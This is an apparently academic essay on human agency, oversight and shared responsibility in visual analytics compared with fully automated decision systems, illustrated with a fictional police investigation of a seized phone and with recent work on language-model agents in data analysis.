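# Human agency and shared responsibility in visual analytics, compared with fully automated decisions

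## Visual analytics and fully automated decisions

Visual analytics combines automated data analysis with interactive visual displays that let a person explore and steer the analysis. The machine sorts, groups and scores more records than anyone could read. The person, here called the analyst, looks at the result on a screen, makes a change, and looks again. Banks, climate researchers, engineers and police forces use visual analytics. In a fully automated decision system, the output takes effect without a person examining the individual case.

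Advocates of visual analytics hold that it is safer than fully automated decision-making, but concede that it makes responsibility for mistakes harder to assign. *Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* (Fischer, Miller and colleagues, 2022) makes both points about police analysis of messages on seized devices. A wrong result there can bring an innocent person under suspicion, and an overlooked message can let a guilty one go.

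### Where the field came from

Visual analytics took shape as a field in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security chartered a National Visualization and Analytics Center, led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), to help counter further attacks. The centre's research agenda, PNNL's *Illuminating the Path*, came out a year later. *Walking the Path* (Wong, Rose and colleagues, 2006) describes the panel behind the agenda, which drew on universities, industry and government. The agenda's *Executive Summary* (Thomas and Cook, 2005) recalls that officials on the day of the attacks had to make decisions under extreme pressure, often without information that would have helped them save lives.

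Thomas and Cook (2005) defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". In *Visual Analytics*, Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) defined it more specifically as combining automated analysis with interactive visualization so that people can understand, reason and decide on the basis of very large and complex data sets. A person reasoning with an interactive chart would meet the 2005 definition, but the 2008 definition also requires automated analysis, which may introduce errors into the result.

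Keim also rewrote the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's well-known rule for designing displays, which was to give an overview first, then let the user zoom, filter and call up details. Keim's version begins "Analyze first, Show the Important". An algorithm therefore picks out what counts as important before the analyst takes a first look. Keim and colleagues warned that any representation favours one interpretation over the others. Their remedy was to let the user manipulate the data and the display repeatedly, and so learn about both.

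One of their examples, the analysis of movement data, shows how the work is divided between computer and analyst. A raw plot of a large collection of GPS positions is unreadable. A database query extracts the points where people stopped, a clustering algorithm groups those points into frequently visited places, and charts show the days and hours of the stops. The analyst then works out what each place is, such as a home or a workplace. Keim and colleagues thought in 2008 that GPS records alone carried too little meaning for a machine to identify the places.

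### The interactive loop

In the interactive loop, the system shows results, the analyst responds, and the system recomputes. A lot of later work builds on the model of this loop in *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014), which has a computer half and a human half. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how a police analyst might go through the model when examining the phone of a man who may be selling forged certificates.

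The computer half starts with data, which here means the messages, their times and senders, and the attached pictures. A model is anything the machine computes from the data, from a single average to a trained classifier that scores every message for relevance. The visualization is a drawing of the data or the model, for instance a grid of contacts in which darker cells mean higher scores.

The human half starts with an action, a single step to which the system gives a distinct response. For example, the analyst sorts the contacts by how often they mention money. A finding is anything interesting she then observes, including the absence of a pattern she expected. Suppose one contact keeps naming large sums next to the word "stamps". This fact about the data becomes an insight when she interprets it with what she knows of the case and sees that the sums are too large for postage but match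 the going price of a forged certificate. From the insight she forms a hypothesis, a testable assumption about the case, that "stamps" is code for certificates. She searches the other chats for the word. If the evidence convinces her, she has knowledge, for which Sacha and colleagues borrow the definition "justified belief".

They arrange these steps in three loops. In the exploration loop, actions lead to findings, which lead to further actions. The verification loop steers exploration towards evidence for or against a hypothesis. In the knowledge generation loop, what the analyst has come to trust shapes the next hypothesis. Analysts often run several loops at once, in no fixed order.

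Some user actions change much more than others. Zooming in on a contact leaves the scores unchanged, whereas rebuilding the model can change every display that follows. Sacha and colleagues examined this difference in Jigsaw, a system for exploring document collections. Its users could choose documents around which the algorithm would form clusters, but they could not adjust how the system prepared the data on loading or change the designers' colour schemes. A highly interactive system can therefore still leave users no control over many of the choices that shape a result.

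In 2014 Sacha and colleagues thought that a machine could take over only part of the loop. It could suggest actions and detect patterns during exploration, but during verification it could do little beyond helping analysts record and organise their results. It could generate hypotheses only about relations in the data, not about the world behind it. They also ruled out automating the step from insight to knowledge, but this followed from their definition of knowledge as something an analyst comes to trust, so it gives no information about what machines can do. The other limits are now dated. *Multimedia and Visual Analytics in the Agentic Era* (2025) points out that their model assumes an expert user in full control, while current AI models hold knowledge and can derive more by reasoning. *EVis+* (2026) lists several recent tools that automate more of the analysis with language models and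 software agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. One of these tools, HypoChainer, uses a language model and a database of biomedical facts to support work on scientific hypotheses.

Critics have found other faults in the model. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) objects that "justified belief" is too thin a definition of knowledge and ignores the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. In *Towards a Theory of Analytical Behaviour*, Booth, Gibbins and Galanis (2019) surveyed nine models of how people work with computers, five of them from visual analytics. All five, including Sacha's, describe what users should do rather than what they actually do. Sacha and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that their model reflects an ideal case, and that real users often do not know what a system can do or lack the expertise to follow its methods. According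 to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), some people start without a hypothesis and look at a ready-made dashboard until something catches their eye. The model is best read as a map of the points where a person could intervene, and whether people do so is an empirical question.

### Three ways to search a seized phone

Discussions of "human oversight" often fail to distinguish three arrangements: a system that decides alone, a machine output with human sign-off, and interactive analysis. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper by Lavigne, Kortemaa and other defence researchers from NATO countries, places visual analytics in the middle of a spectrum from manual control to full automation. In this middle region, users perform a task with the machine in a "continuous dialogue" rather than delegating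 it, and the human still decides.

The 2025 survey separates analytical decisions, such as which chart to draw, from final decisions to act in the world, such as which medicine to give a patient. For a seized phone, the analytical decision is which messages are relevant. Other people later make the final decisions about whom to charge and whom to convict, but they will mostly read the messages already selected as relevant.

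Suppose the phone holds 40,000 messages, and a classifier scores each one's relevance from 0 to 1. (The numbers are invented.) Three hundred messages score above 0.8. One message, in which a man called Carlos offers "stamps" for sale, scores 0.3 because nothing in the classifier's training linked stamps to crime.

If the system decides alone, it copies the 300 messages into the case file and leaves out the rest, and nobody checks the selection first. The investigator who opens the file sees the messages but not their scores, and cannot change how they were selected. Somebody chose the threshold of 0.8, perhaps years earlier and for other cases.

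With sign-off, an officer who took no part in producing the list receives the 300 messages and approves them. He can strike out a message that is plainly about a hospital visit, or refuse the whole list. He does not see the other 39,700 messages, including Carlos's, and cannot change the threshold. However careful he is, he can catch false alarms but not messages that were wrongly left out.

In interactive analysis, the analyst can still examine the whole collection. Fischer and colleagues describe a tool called HyperMatrix, which estimates who is talking about which topics. It shows a matrix of the people in the conversations rather than a finished list, groups those who write about similar things, and uses colour to show the model's confidence in each prediction. The analyst can zoom from the overview into smaller, more detailed displays inside the matrix, choose methods, cutoffs and thresholds,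 and correct the model.

The analyst corrects the system through active learning, in which the system presents selected examples for her to label and updates its model from the answers. Labelling all 40,000 messages by hand would defeat the purpose, so the system requests a label only where it needs one. Fischer and colleagues also use the term for cases in which the analyst volunteers examples, marking relevant passages green and irrelevant ones red. In the phone example, the analyst marks a few messages about "stamps" as relevant. The system recomputes, and Carlos's message may rise from 0.3 to near the top. Before the change becomes permanent, HyperMatrix previews which entries it would classify differently and by how much, and prompts the analyst to look for side effects, such as flagging messages from genuine stamp collectors. She then accepts or rejects the change.

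Interactive analysis differs from sign-off in that the person helps produce the result. Using interactive software does not guarantee this. An analyst who opens HyperMatrix, leaves every setting unchanged and exports the opening view has done little more than sign off. Human approval does not distinguish the two either, because Lavigne and colleagues expect joint work to include human approval of the machine's actions as well.

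### The case of Martin and the Medics

Fischer and colleagues build their ethical discussion around a story. It is invented, though they wrote it while working with criminal investigators in PEGASUS, a German research project on how police can use large data sets against organised crime. (It has no connection with the spyware of the same name.)

Martin is a police officer in the organised crime unit of the federal police. He is investigating a group called The Medics, which sells forged COVID-19 vaccination passports through the messaging service Telegram. Its members include Chris, Carlos and Eggert, whom Martin does not yet know about. They write to each other under pseudonyms and partly in code. They also write to friends and to their girlfriends, Sarah and Marta, who know nothing about the business.

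Through ordinary police work, Martin finds Chris, apparently a low-level member. Police stop Chris in traffic, find blank vaccination certificates on him and arrest him. Martin seizes his phone, hoping to reach the people in charge. A judge, Robert, grants a search warrant. The phone has no protection, and Martin extracts the Telegram chats. He remembers that his superior, Dr. D, has asked him to try AutoCommAnalyzer, a program that the police recently bought from a multinational firm, AI-Tech Corp, during a government push to digitise police work. He looks through the training notes by Molly, the head developer, and tries to recall how the software should direct him to the relevant messages. Its machine learning model was trained on texts by two people, Alf and Bert.

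The software lists Chris's most frequent contacts, with Sarah at the top, and has flagged words such as "package" and "hospital" in her chat. Martin reads the chat, sees explicit images, and finds that the package was a delivery and the hospital stay was for a broken ankle. In a second chat, the software has highlighted sums of money. Martin reads it and realises that someone has been selling expensive "stamps". The chat also contains names and addresses. He searches all the chats for stamp sales and finds one with Carlos, which includes a surname, and one from a "Big E", which includes an address. A national register lists a Carlos who once shared a flat with Chris, and only one Eggert living at the address. Martin submits his report. Weeks later, in court, a second judge, Muller, questions him about his findings. Chris, Carlos and Eggert admit their guilt and are sentenced for document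 falsification, and what Martin learned is used in other investigations.

Fischer and colleagues sort the people affected by such a case into four groups, which they offer as a rough guide rather than a complete list.

- Data subjects are the people whose data the software processes. Chris is a target and Carlos a suspected one. The customers are still unidentified, Sarah is an uninvolved third party, and Alf and Bert are in the group because the model learned from their writing.
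- Governmental authorities include Martin, who is the analyst, and Dr. D, for the police leadership. The two judges belong here as well, along with data protection regulators, parliament and politicians. The police force is also what later discussion will call the deployer, the organisation that buys a system and puts its staff to work with it.
- The software provider is AI-Tech Corp: Molly and her fellow developers, the management, and the investors behind them. Fischer and colleagues note that such a firm rarely controls its whole product, because it relies on models, data and components from elsewhere.
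- Civil society covers the press, human rights groups, whistleblowers and others who argue in public about what the police may do.

Interests conflict within these groups as well as between them. Police leaders may press for quick results and promote automation for its efficiency, while judges worry that a trial will collapse over a questionable method. Managers at the firm have to weigh the cost of an ethically sound system when investors want a profit and police customers want something fast and usable.

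Fischer and colleagues specify that AutoCommAnalyzer is "current but non-visual analytics software", so that the story can show the problems that they then propose to remedy with visual analytics. It is not a fully automated decision system either, because Martin reads chats, throws out false flags and runs the search that turns up Carlos and Eggert. But nothing in the story lets him see why the software flagged "package", or correct the model once he knows what "stamps" means. After the story, Fischer and colleagues describe what HyperMatrix would allow Martin to do. They do not replay the investigation to see whether it comes out differently, and they never give the phone to a system that decides alone.

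The ending is also convenient. All three men confess, so nobody has to find out whether Martin's analysis would have survived a challenge, and the reader never learns what the software missed. The story illustrates well who has a stake in such a case, but it is not evidence that one arrangement works better than another.

Fischer and colleagues claim that visual analytics, "through its human agency approach, is superior to fully-automated systems", and that it brings "additional burdens through the distribution of responsibility". Agency here means the analyst's effective power to choose the questions, methods, interpretation and conclusion. The superiority claim comes from people with a stake in the method. Daniel Keim of the University of Konstanz co-wrote the 2008 definition, the 2014 model and this paper, although his co-authors on this paper include ethicists and scholars of science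 and technology as well as computer scientists. The burdens come from the same involvement that gives analysts agency. Martin's thresholds and labels help to produce the list of suspects, so he cannot attribute it to the machine alone. His choices also mean that Molly cannot claim to have known what her software would do.

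## What it means for an analyst to have agency

An analyst has agency to the extent that she has effective power over five things:

- the question, for instance whether to look for the leaders of a forgery ring or for its customers;
- the data and the method, meaning which phones and chats go into the analysis and what the machine does with them;
- the parameters, which are the adjustable settings of a method, such as the score above which a message counts as relevant;
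- the interpretation, such as reading "stamps" as code for forged certificates;
- the final decision about what to report as a finding. (Whether to charge anyone is a later decision, and someone else's.)

An analyst has effective power over a result if choosing differently would change it and she has the information, time and authority to choose differently. A slider that barely changes the output does not give her this power, and neither does an important setting that nobody has told her about. She can have this power without using it.

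An analyst can hold some of these powers and lack others. Martin, the police officer in Fischer and colleagues' story, chose his own question, worked out what "stamps" meant and decided what to report. The software firm had chosen the method, which he could not correct. HyperMatrix would have let him set thresholds and retrain the classifier by labelling messages. The powers also affect one another. Martin could interpret only the chats he opened, and the software put Sarah's at the top of the list.

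### Autonomy, oversight and the feeling of control

Engineers mostly use "autonomy" for machines. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Victor Riley proposed in 1989 to classify automation by its intelligence (what it knows) and its autonomy (its authority to act). A program with high autonomy takes many steps without asking. That doesn't determine how much power the analyst keeps, because she may still have set the question and may be able to undo every step. People also have autonomy when they direct their own affairs. Martin has rather little of it at work, since his superior asked him to try the new program, but that alone does not stop him from having agency within the analysis.

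Oversight is the power to watch what a machine or another person does and to stop or reject it. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* describes human agency, oversight and AI literacy as interwoven concepts that still lack a clear definition. Agency and oversight overlap at the final decision, but the officer who signs off a list of 300 messages oversees the list without having any say in how the machine made it.

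The sense of agency is the feeling of being in control, and interface designers have tried to give it to users for decades. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* discusses one of Ben Shneiderman's "golden rules" of interface design, which is based on the observation that users strongly want to feel in charge. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, highly automated systems can weaken this feeling, and operators then tend to put in less effort and become less willing to accept the system's decisions.

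However, a designer can preserve a user's sense of agency without giving the user any more power. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* describes intelligent systems that influence a person's decisions while leaving the sense of agency intact. One example is an alarm clock that wakes its owner 15 minutes earlier than she set it, because bad weather will slow her journey to a meeting.

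### How little control people ask for

Forecasting experiments give some idea of how poorly people's reactions to an algorithm can match their actual power over it. People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people modify the algorithm's output would change their minds.

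In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned more money. Participants could use a statistical model, which they were truthfully told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model. Among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A third group could overrule the model completely, but only for 10 of the 20 students, and 73% of them chose it.

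The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could make no adjustment, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those allowed to adjust by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those allowed 5, and 68% of those allowed 2. The last three figures did not differ detectably, even though an adjustment of 2 percentiles, about a ninth of the model's average error, could do very little to correct a bad forecast.

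Satisfaction behaved the same way in the third study. People who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied with the process as people with a free hand, and both groups were more satisfied than people who could change nothing. When participants then chose a procedure for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to make adjustments opted to use the model with no adjustments at all, against 12% of those who had been stuck with its output. It seems that having some control made people readier to give it up. (Dietvorst and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that the second group never made forecasts of their own and so got no feedback on how bad they were.)

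The researchers measured choices and satisfaction, not how much in control people felt, so the evidence about the sense of agency is indirect. It is still a warning to anyone buying software, because a supplier could add a nearly useless slider to a police system and see both uptake and satisfaction rise. Even the participants with the most freedom could not change the nine facts or the way the model weighed them.

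More freedom did not produce better forecasts either. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who chose free adjustment missed by 20.25. But the participants had no information about the students that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can help when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. Martin has such information once he knows what a forged certificate costs.

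### Does automation cost agency?

In 1997 Shneiderman debated this question in public with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that learn a user's interests and take the initiative on her behalf. Shneiderman wanted direct manipulation, in which the user acts on objects she can see on the screen, as when she drags a file to the trash. As he recalls in *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, his objection was about control. He argued that people who depend on a machine have to be able to anticipate what it will do, because they, not the machine, are responsible for the outcome. Maes had a reasonable case too, since nobody can manipulate 40,000 messages one at a time. Early products did not help her case. Microsoft's Clippy, an animated paper clip released in 1996, became notorious for offering unneeded help.

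Both positions fit on a line with full human control at one end and full automation at the other. Engineers had used such a line since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation. It implies that more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that treating the two as a trade-off is a mistake, one he had repeated in his own textbook. He proposed separate axes for human control and automation, with most designers aiming to be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make finer cuts than she could by hand, while a mousetrap is low on both axes.

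Jeffrey Heer's *Agency plus Automation* (2019) makes a similar argument. Shneiderman credits Heer with breaking new ground in using automation to support human control, through worked examples from data cleaning, exploratory data visualization and language translation. In all three tasks, a machine can propose a next step that the person can accept, change or ignore.

The two axes are an improvement on the single line, but human control and automation still trade off in some cases, and Shneiderman names several. An airbag has to open before a driver could approve it. A machine that plays the piano for someone doesn't help her learn to play it. Some automation is meant to limit human control, such as the interlock that prevents a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

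An analyst searching a seized phone has no deadline like an airbag's, but his attention is limited. Suppose the machine scores 40,000 messages against a description of relevance that Martin wrote. He loses no control worth having, since he could never have read them all, and he can now find messages he would have missed. Now suppose the machine also decides what counts as relevant. Martin keeps control of that choice only if he can see it and has time to reconsider it. He can probably check two such choices, but if the machine makes two hundred, he will check a few and trust the rest, even if each has an "undo" button. Automation and control can increase together when the machine carries out choices the analyst has made, but they start to conflict when it makes choices faster than the analyst can review them.

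Shneiderman supports his scheme with examples but offers no unit for either axis, so nobody can yet plot real systems on it and see how often "high on both" occurs. At least one well-known pair of tools fits the older view, in which more user control means less automation. Voyager, a program for exploring data, showed users fully designed charts. Its successor, Voyager 2, specified only part of each design and let users edit the rest. According to Monadjemi and colleagues, this lower level of automation let users express their preferences.

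### How existing systems divide agency

Monadjemi and colleagues studied how agency is split in practice by collecting 36 papers that present visual analytics systems and describe them as "mixed-initiative", meaning either the person or the machine can take the next step. Two reviewers coded each paper for what the person and the machine each contribute, then settled their disagreements.

The machine did not explicitly set the goal in any of the 36 systems. People set constraints on acceptable solutions in 18 systems and edited the machine's recommendations in 14. The machine's most common contribution, in 19 systems, was to recommend actions. The systems fell into only five levels of a ten-level scale of automation derived from Sheridan and Verplank's. About half offered the user a short list of options (the review gives both 18 and 20 as the number), and few were more automated than that.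 One tool for sorting documents into topics proposes merging or splitting a group, and does so if the user clicks "accept". The most automated systems, such as the original Voyager, act first and inform the user afterwards. No system ran the whole process by itself while allowing efficient hand-offs between person and machine.

The analyst appears to be in charge almost everywhere, but there are reasons to discount this result. The sample contains research prototypes whose makers chose the label "mixed-initiative", and they presumably like human control more than the average software vendor does. The coding also records how papers describe a design, which reveals little about how people use it. Monadjemi and colleagues themselves write that these systems assume a human who sets the goals, and that recommendations may shape goals implicitly. For example, if an analyst always starts with the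 first item on a recommended list, the ranking partly determines her question, but the coding would not record this.

The evaluations do not settle how much power users have. The most common method, used in 17 of the 36 papers, was to interview potential users. Only eight papers compared the joint system with a person or a machine working alone. Given Dietvorst's experiments, favourable interviews are weak evidence that users have much power, because people allowed only a two-percentile adjustment might give them too.

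### When software agents choose the methods and views

In all these systems, designers decided in advance which methods and charts the analyst could use. Software agents built on language models can now make those decisions during the analysis. In *Agentic Visualization*, Dhanoa, Wolter and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to let agents do this while keeping the analyst in control. They reexamined existing visualization systems, many of them older than language models, and extracted eleven recurring design patterns.

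Four patterns describe agent roles. A forager searches large data sets for relevant material, an "analyst" agent suggests where to start and what to look at next, a chart creator draws charts, and a storyteller turns findings into a narrative. Three patterns concern communication: a shared timeline of insights, an indicator of progress, and a log of what people and agents did to the data. The other four cover ways to coordinate agents, such as sending several to scout a data set in parallel or setting one to monitor incoming data and raise an alert.

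Dhanoa and colleagues recommend giving agents lower-level work, such as processing data and detecting patterns, and reserving hypotheses, contextual judgments and conclusions for people. Of the five powers, the agent would get much of the method and the parameters, and the analyst would keep the question, the interpretation and the final decision. This division is sensible, but some agents in their own catalogue do work it reserves for people. Snowy, one of their examples of an "analyst" agent, proposes questions to ask of the data, and a storyteller agent proposes an interpretation. They concede that a person has to review the storyteller's output for accuracy, and that this is hard for someone without the knowledge to evaluate it.

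Systems from 2026 vary considerably in how much they leave to the analyst. *HiLSVA* (2026) presents a system for scientific images in which a person and several agents build the visualization together. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026) lists other systems that direct their own analysis. In *WidgetVA* (2026), the agent operates the interactive display. At each turn it receives the user's query, the current view and a list of possible actions. It can then answer, change the view, or inspect the view for more evidence, and the result feeds into its next turn. A machine therefore fills both roles in the interactive loop. In the 2014 model by Sacha and colleagues, the human did the clicking and filtering. Because an agent can now do this too, a log of clicks and filters is no longer evidence that a person was exploring.

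Luo, Shen and Luo (2026) survey the field and sort the roles that agents play across the workflow. In *Agentic Dashboards*, Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026) argue that the designer should set the agent's limits. Instead of building a fixed application, the designer writes a specification that bounds what the agent may decide, which the paper calls a "decision space". It states the purpose and setting of the analysis, the constraints on the agent and the checks that results must pass. It can also state the data, the desired outputs and how the views should respond to the user. For a seized phone, a constraint might forbid the agent to discard a chat without approval, and a check might trigger a warning when a chat is full of slang that the classifier wasn't trained on.

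Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with air pollution in a city. An expert asks how July was different. The agent builds three linked views: a daily trend, a map of the measuring stations, and air quality grouped by wind direction. She selects the stations along a highway and asks what is different there. The agent separates those stations from the rest and adds a comparison of pollutants that highlights nitrogen dioxide. It also proposes removing the wind view as less relevant, and she approves.

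The analyst asked both questions, and the final decision is hers. The agent chose the comparison and partly interpreted the result by highlighting nitrogen dioxide. In the last step, she approved the removal of the wind view, where she might have noticed if the wind had been carrying fumes from a factory to those stations. Whether she exercised power in approving this depends on whether she understood what the view could have shown her.

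Lee and colleagues are open about such dangers. An agent may misread the question, pick a method that does not suit the data, or change the workspace without the expert noticing, and the dashboard may look correct all the same. They want consequential decisions to be visible and reversible, with program code enforcing the limits that should not depend on how an agent reads its instructions. Theirs is a vision paper with an illustrative scenario and no user study, so whether experts would catch these failures is unknown. (Evidence from other settings on how supervising a machine affects skill and attention comes later.)

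Agents can increase an analyst's power as well as reduce it. The users of Jigsaw, the document explorer that Sacha and colleagues examined, could not change how the system prepared their documents. An analyst with a coding agent can ask for a different preparation in plain words, even if she cannot program. This gives her more power over the method, provided she knows what to ask for and can find out what the agent did. The designer also gains power, because she decides in advance, through the specification, which requests the agent may grant. In Martin's case, the designer would be Molly, who has never seen the phone.

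### Three hard cases

The first case is an analyst who can only move a threshold. If she lowers it from 0.8 to 0.25 for the seized phone, Carlos's message, which scores 0.3, makes the list. This gives her much more power than a two-percentile adjustment, because it changes what she can find. But the longer list takes more time to read. If 9,000 messages (an invented number) score above 0.25, reading them at 20 seconds each takes 50 hours. She cannot mark "stamps" as important, so Carlos's message stays below thousands of less useful ones. She has agency over the threshold but not the method, and how much that is worth depends on how well the scores already rank the messages, which she cannot change.

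It is harder to say how much agency an analyst has when she approves an agent's finished dashboard. Suppose she typed "find out who runs this group" and an hour later received a network of contacts with Carlos and Eggert at the centre. She set the question, so she has done more than the officer who signs off a list. The rest of her agency depends on what she could have done before approving. If she could have seen which chats the agent left out, rerun the analysis with other settings, and spent a day on it, then she had agency over all five things and decided not to use most of it. If the dashboard was a static picture with an "approve" button, she controlled only the question and a final veto. Analysts in these two situations may behave identically and leave the same log of clicks, but the difference matters for responsibility because only the first could have examined the agent's work and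 chose not to.

Some officials may overrule a machine on paper but lack the time or authority to do it. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person does little more than approve a machine's output. In one of his cases, border control, algorithms analyse airline passenger records and social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to a group of criminals. Police officers choose the probability above which they will check someone. They can ignore any suggestion, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because the police also use the searches to test and calibrate the system, so even a fruitless search is useful. He bases this on conversations with people who know the field, so the evidence is thin. Because the officers can help to improve the algorithm afterwards, they have some power over the method,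 but in practice none over the case in front of them.

Wagner also cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The estimate is for ordinary border checks, but he infers that guards would get no longer to assess an algorithm's result. The same pace can easily arise in office work, where an officer with one hour to approve the 300 messages has 12 seconds for each.

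Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to such an officer, whose circumstances are invented.

| Criterion | What points to quasi-automation | The officer with one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Little time for the task | 12 seconds a message |
| Qualification | Little preparation for the task | Half a day's training on the software |
| Liability | Heavy liability for the person if the system fails | He signs, and answers for mistakes |
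| Support | Little help with demanding or disturbing work | None |
| Adaptation | The person has to fit the system | He takes the messages in the order given |
| Information | Relevant information is missing | No scores, and none of the other 39,700 messages |
| Agency | No authority to change the outcome, or very rare use of it | He needs his superior's permission to reject the list |

The officer does badly on all seven criteria. Time, qualification, information and authority directly affect whether his power is effective, but liability and support do not. If his employer gave him a counsellor and immunity from blame, he would still have 12 seconds a message. Heavy liability instead suggests why he is there, since an organisation that wants someone to blame has little reason to give him time.

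Wagner gives no cut-off for any criterion. One of his criteria, that a person with real agency should regularly change the machine's decisions, is easy to misread. If 297 of the 300 messages are relevant, a careful officer will strike out only three, and that rate of overruling is almost as low as that of a careless officer who approves them all. A low rate is a bad sign only if the machine made many mistakes that the officer could have found, and someone has to check the messages independently to know that.

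## The argument that interactive analysis is safer than full automation

An analyst with effective power over an analysis can make its result better or worse. Advocates of visual analytics expect her to improve it on balance. "Safer" here means that the person and the machine together make fewer or less harmful mistakes than the machine would if its output took effect unexamined.

### Six claimed advantages

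Fischer and colleagues list six advantages of visual analytics for police work:

- Agency: analysts who work with a system as a partner are less likely to obey it blindly. The paper describes officers who follow a machine's recommendation even when they disagree with it, because this protects them if something goes wrong.
- Privacy: the system selects which conversations to show, so no officer has to read about Sarah's private life.
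- Fairness: a system trained on past criminal records can carry old prejudices into new cases, and an analyst can inspect its reasoning and correct it.
- Efficiency: visual summaries help investigators find faint traces in very large collections.
- Literacy: people who use a system every day learn how it behaves, and can share what they learn with colleagues.
- Customisation: criminal groups differ from one another and deliberately change their methods to defeat pattern-based searches, so it helps if an expert can adapt the system to the case.

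Interactive analysis is more private and efficient than having an officer read the whole phone, but it has neither advantage over full automation, which is at least as fast and doesn't require any officer to look at Sarah's chat. Protecting privacy also conflicts with the aim of missing nothing. If Chris had asked Sarah to look after some money, a system that kept her chat out of view would have hidden evidence.

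The case for safety therefore rests mainly on agency, fairness and customisation, with some support from literacy. All of these depend on the analyst correcting the machine well. Fischer and colleagues report no experiment comparing visual analytics with a system that decides alone, so the six advantages are hypotheses.

### How an analyst corrects HyperMatrix

Their main example is HyperMatrix. *Visual Analytics for Temporal Hypergraph Model Exploration* (Fischer, Arya and colleagues, 2020) presents the system and a trial of it on 335,188 posts by 4,904 users of an internet forum well known to law enforcement. Each row of its display is a person and each column is one of 158 topics. The model estimates how strongly each person is connected to each topic and predicts how these connections will change. Colour shows the strength of each connection, and a cutoff hides weak connections. Analysts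 can zoom through six levels, from coloured cells through timelines and keywords to the original text.

Suppose the model sees almost no connection between Carlos and forged documents, and Martin knows better. He selects the cell and enters a new strength between 0 and 1. A 1 means that he is certain of the connection, and a 0.7 leaves room for doubt. The system then partly retrains the model, which takes a few seconds. In simplified form, the calculation is

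new predictions = M(old predictions + correction, relatedness, learned settings)

where M is the model and "relatedness" measures how similar any two people are in the kinds of forum they use. Because of this term, a correction to Carlos also changes the predictions for people related to him. The developers call this a ripple effect. In the preview, a second colour scale marks the predictions that would rise or fall, and Martin can read the text behind any of them before he accepts or rejects the change.

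The correction is worth Martin's time because its ripple effect can improve many predictions. A wrong entry can make many predictions worse in the same way, and the preview is the main protection against that. Martin can influence the value of a cell but can't set the final value, because the developers wanted the output to remain authentically the model's.

Fischer, Arya and colleagues compared HyperMatrix with two other visual tools, IBM's i2 Analyst's Notebook and a research system called PAOHvis, on a subset of 35 users and 65 topics. They also held evaluation sessions with three domain experts. The comparison is relevant to a police force choosing between visual tools, but it doesn't show whether any of them is safer than full automation.

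### Five premises

The safety argument can be rebuilt from five premises:

1. The task is too open for anyone to specify it fully in advance.
2. The analyst knows relevant things that are not in the data.
3. The display makes the machine's errors visible.
4. The analyst notices these errors and corrects them.
5. Her corrections do more good than harm.

The first two are reasons to expect a machine working alone to make mistakes that a person could avoid. The other three must be true for that person's involvement to remove those mistakes.

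### Is the task too open to specify in advance?

Some police tasks are not open-ended. If Martin wants every bank account number on the phone, a program can find them with little steering from him. His search for the leaders of The Medics was open-ended, because he did not know that Carlos existed, or that "stamps" mattered, until he had read some of the chats.

Fischer and colleagues state that visual analytics handles ill-defined tasks better than fully automated systems do. This was easy to accept in 2022, when an automated system for sorting messages was usually a classifier with fixed categories. A software agent built on a language model can read a chat, guess that "stamps" is a code word, and search again, without anyone specifying the code in advance. Open-ended tasks therefore no longer rule out automation, and the comparison now depends on how well agents do them without a person.

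*SciVisAgentBench*, a 2026 test of agents on scientific data, offers only indirect evidence about this premise. Its 108 tasks exclude open-ended exploration so that each has a single right result that can be scored. Experts had to prescribe details such as the drawing method, camera position and colours. If two different pictures would have been equally reasonable, they added constraints or dropped the task. The experts found it laborious to specify tasks completely and had to give up on some, which is some evidence for the premise.

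Even on these closed tasks, the agents were unreliable. *SciVisAgentBench* tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.2. In the largest group of tasks, which used the visualization program ParaView, Codex succeeded at least once in three attempts on 94% of tasks but all three times on only 52%. In another group, agents had to identify an unlabelled object by adjusting how it was displayed. Codex finished 93% of these runs without a technical error but scored 43 overall, compared with 76 on its best group of tasks. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The gap between finishing and being right is of more lasting interest, because a person who sees only that a run has finished learns little about whether to trust the result.

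The user study of *HiLSVA*, in which a person and several agents build a scientific image together, varied how much the person was involved. Twelve people, from novices to visualization experts, each did three tasks under three settings. In the first, the agents worked with minimal intervention, in the second, the user could give guidance, and in the third, the system also asked for guidance and learned from it. The average times were 9.8, 11.7 and 13.5 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants chose their own setting for a fourth task, seven chose the most automated one, two the middle one and three the most interactive.

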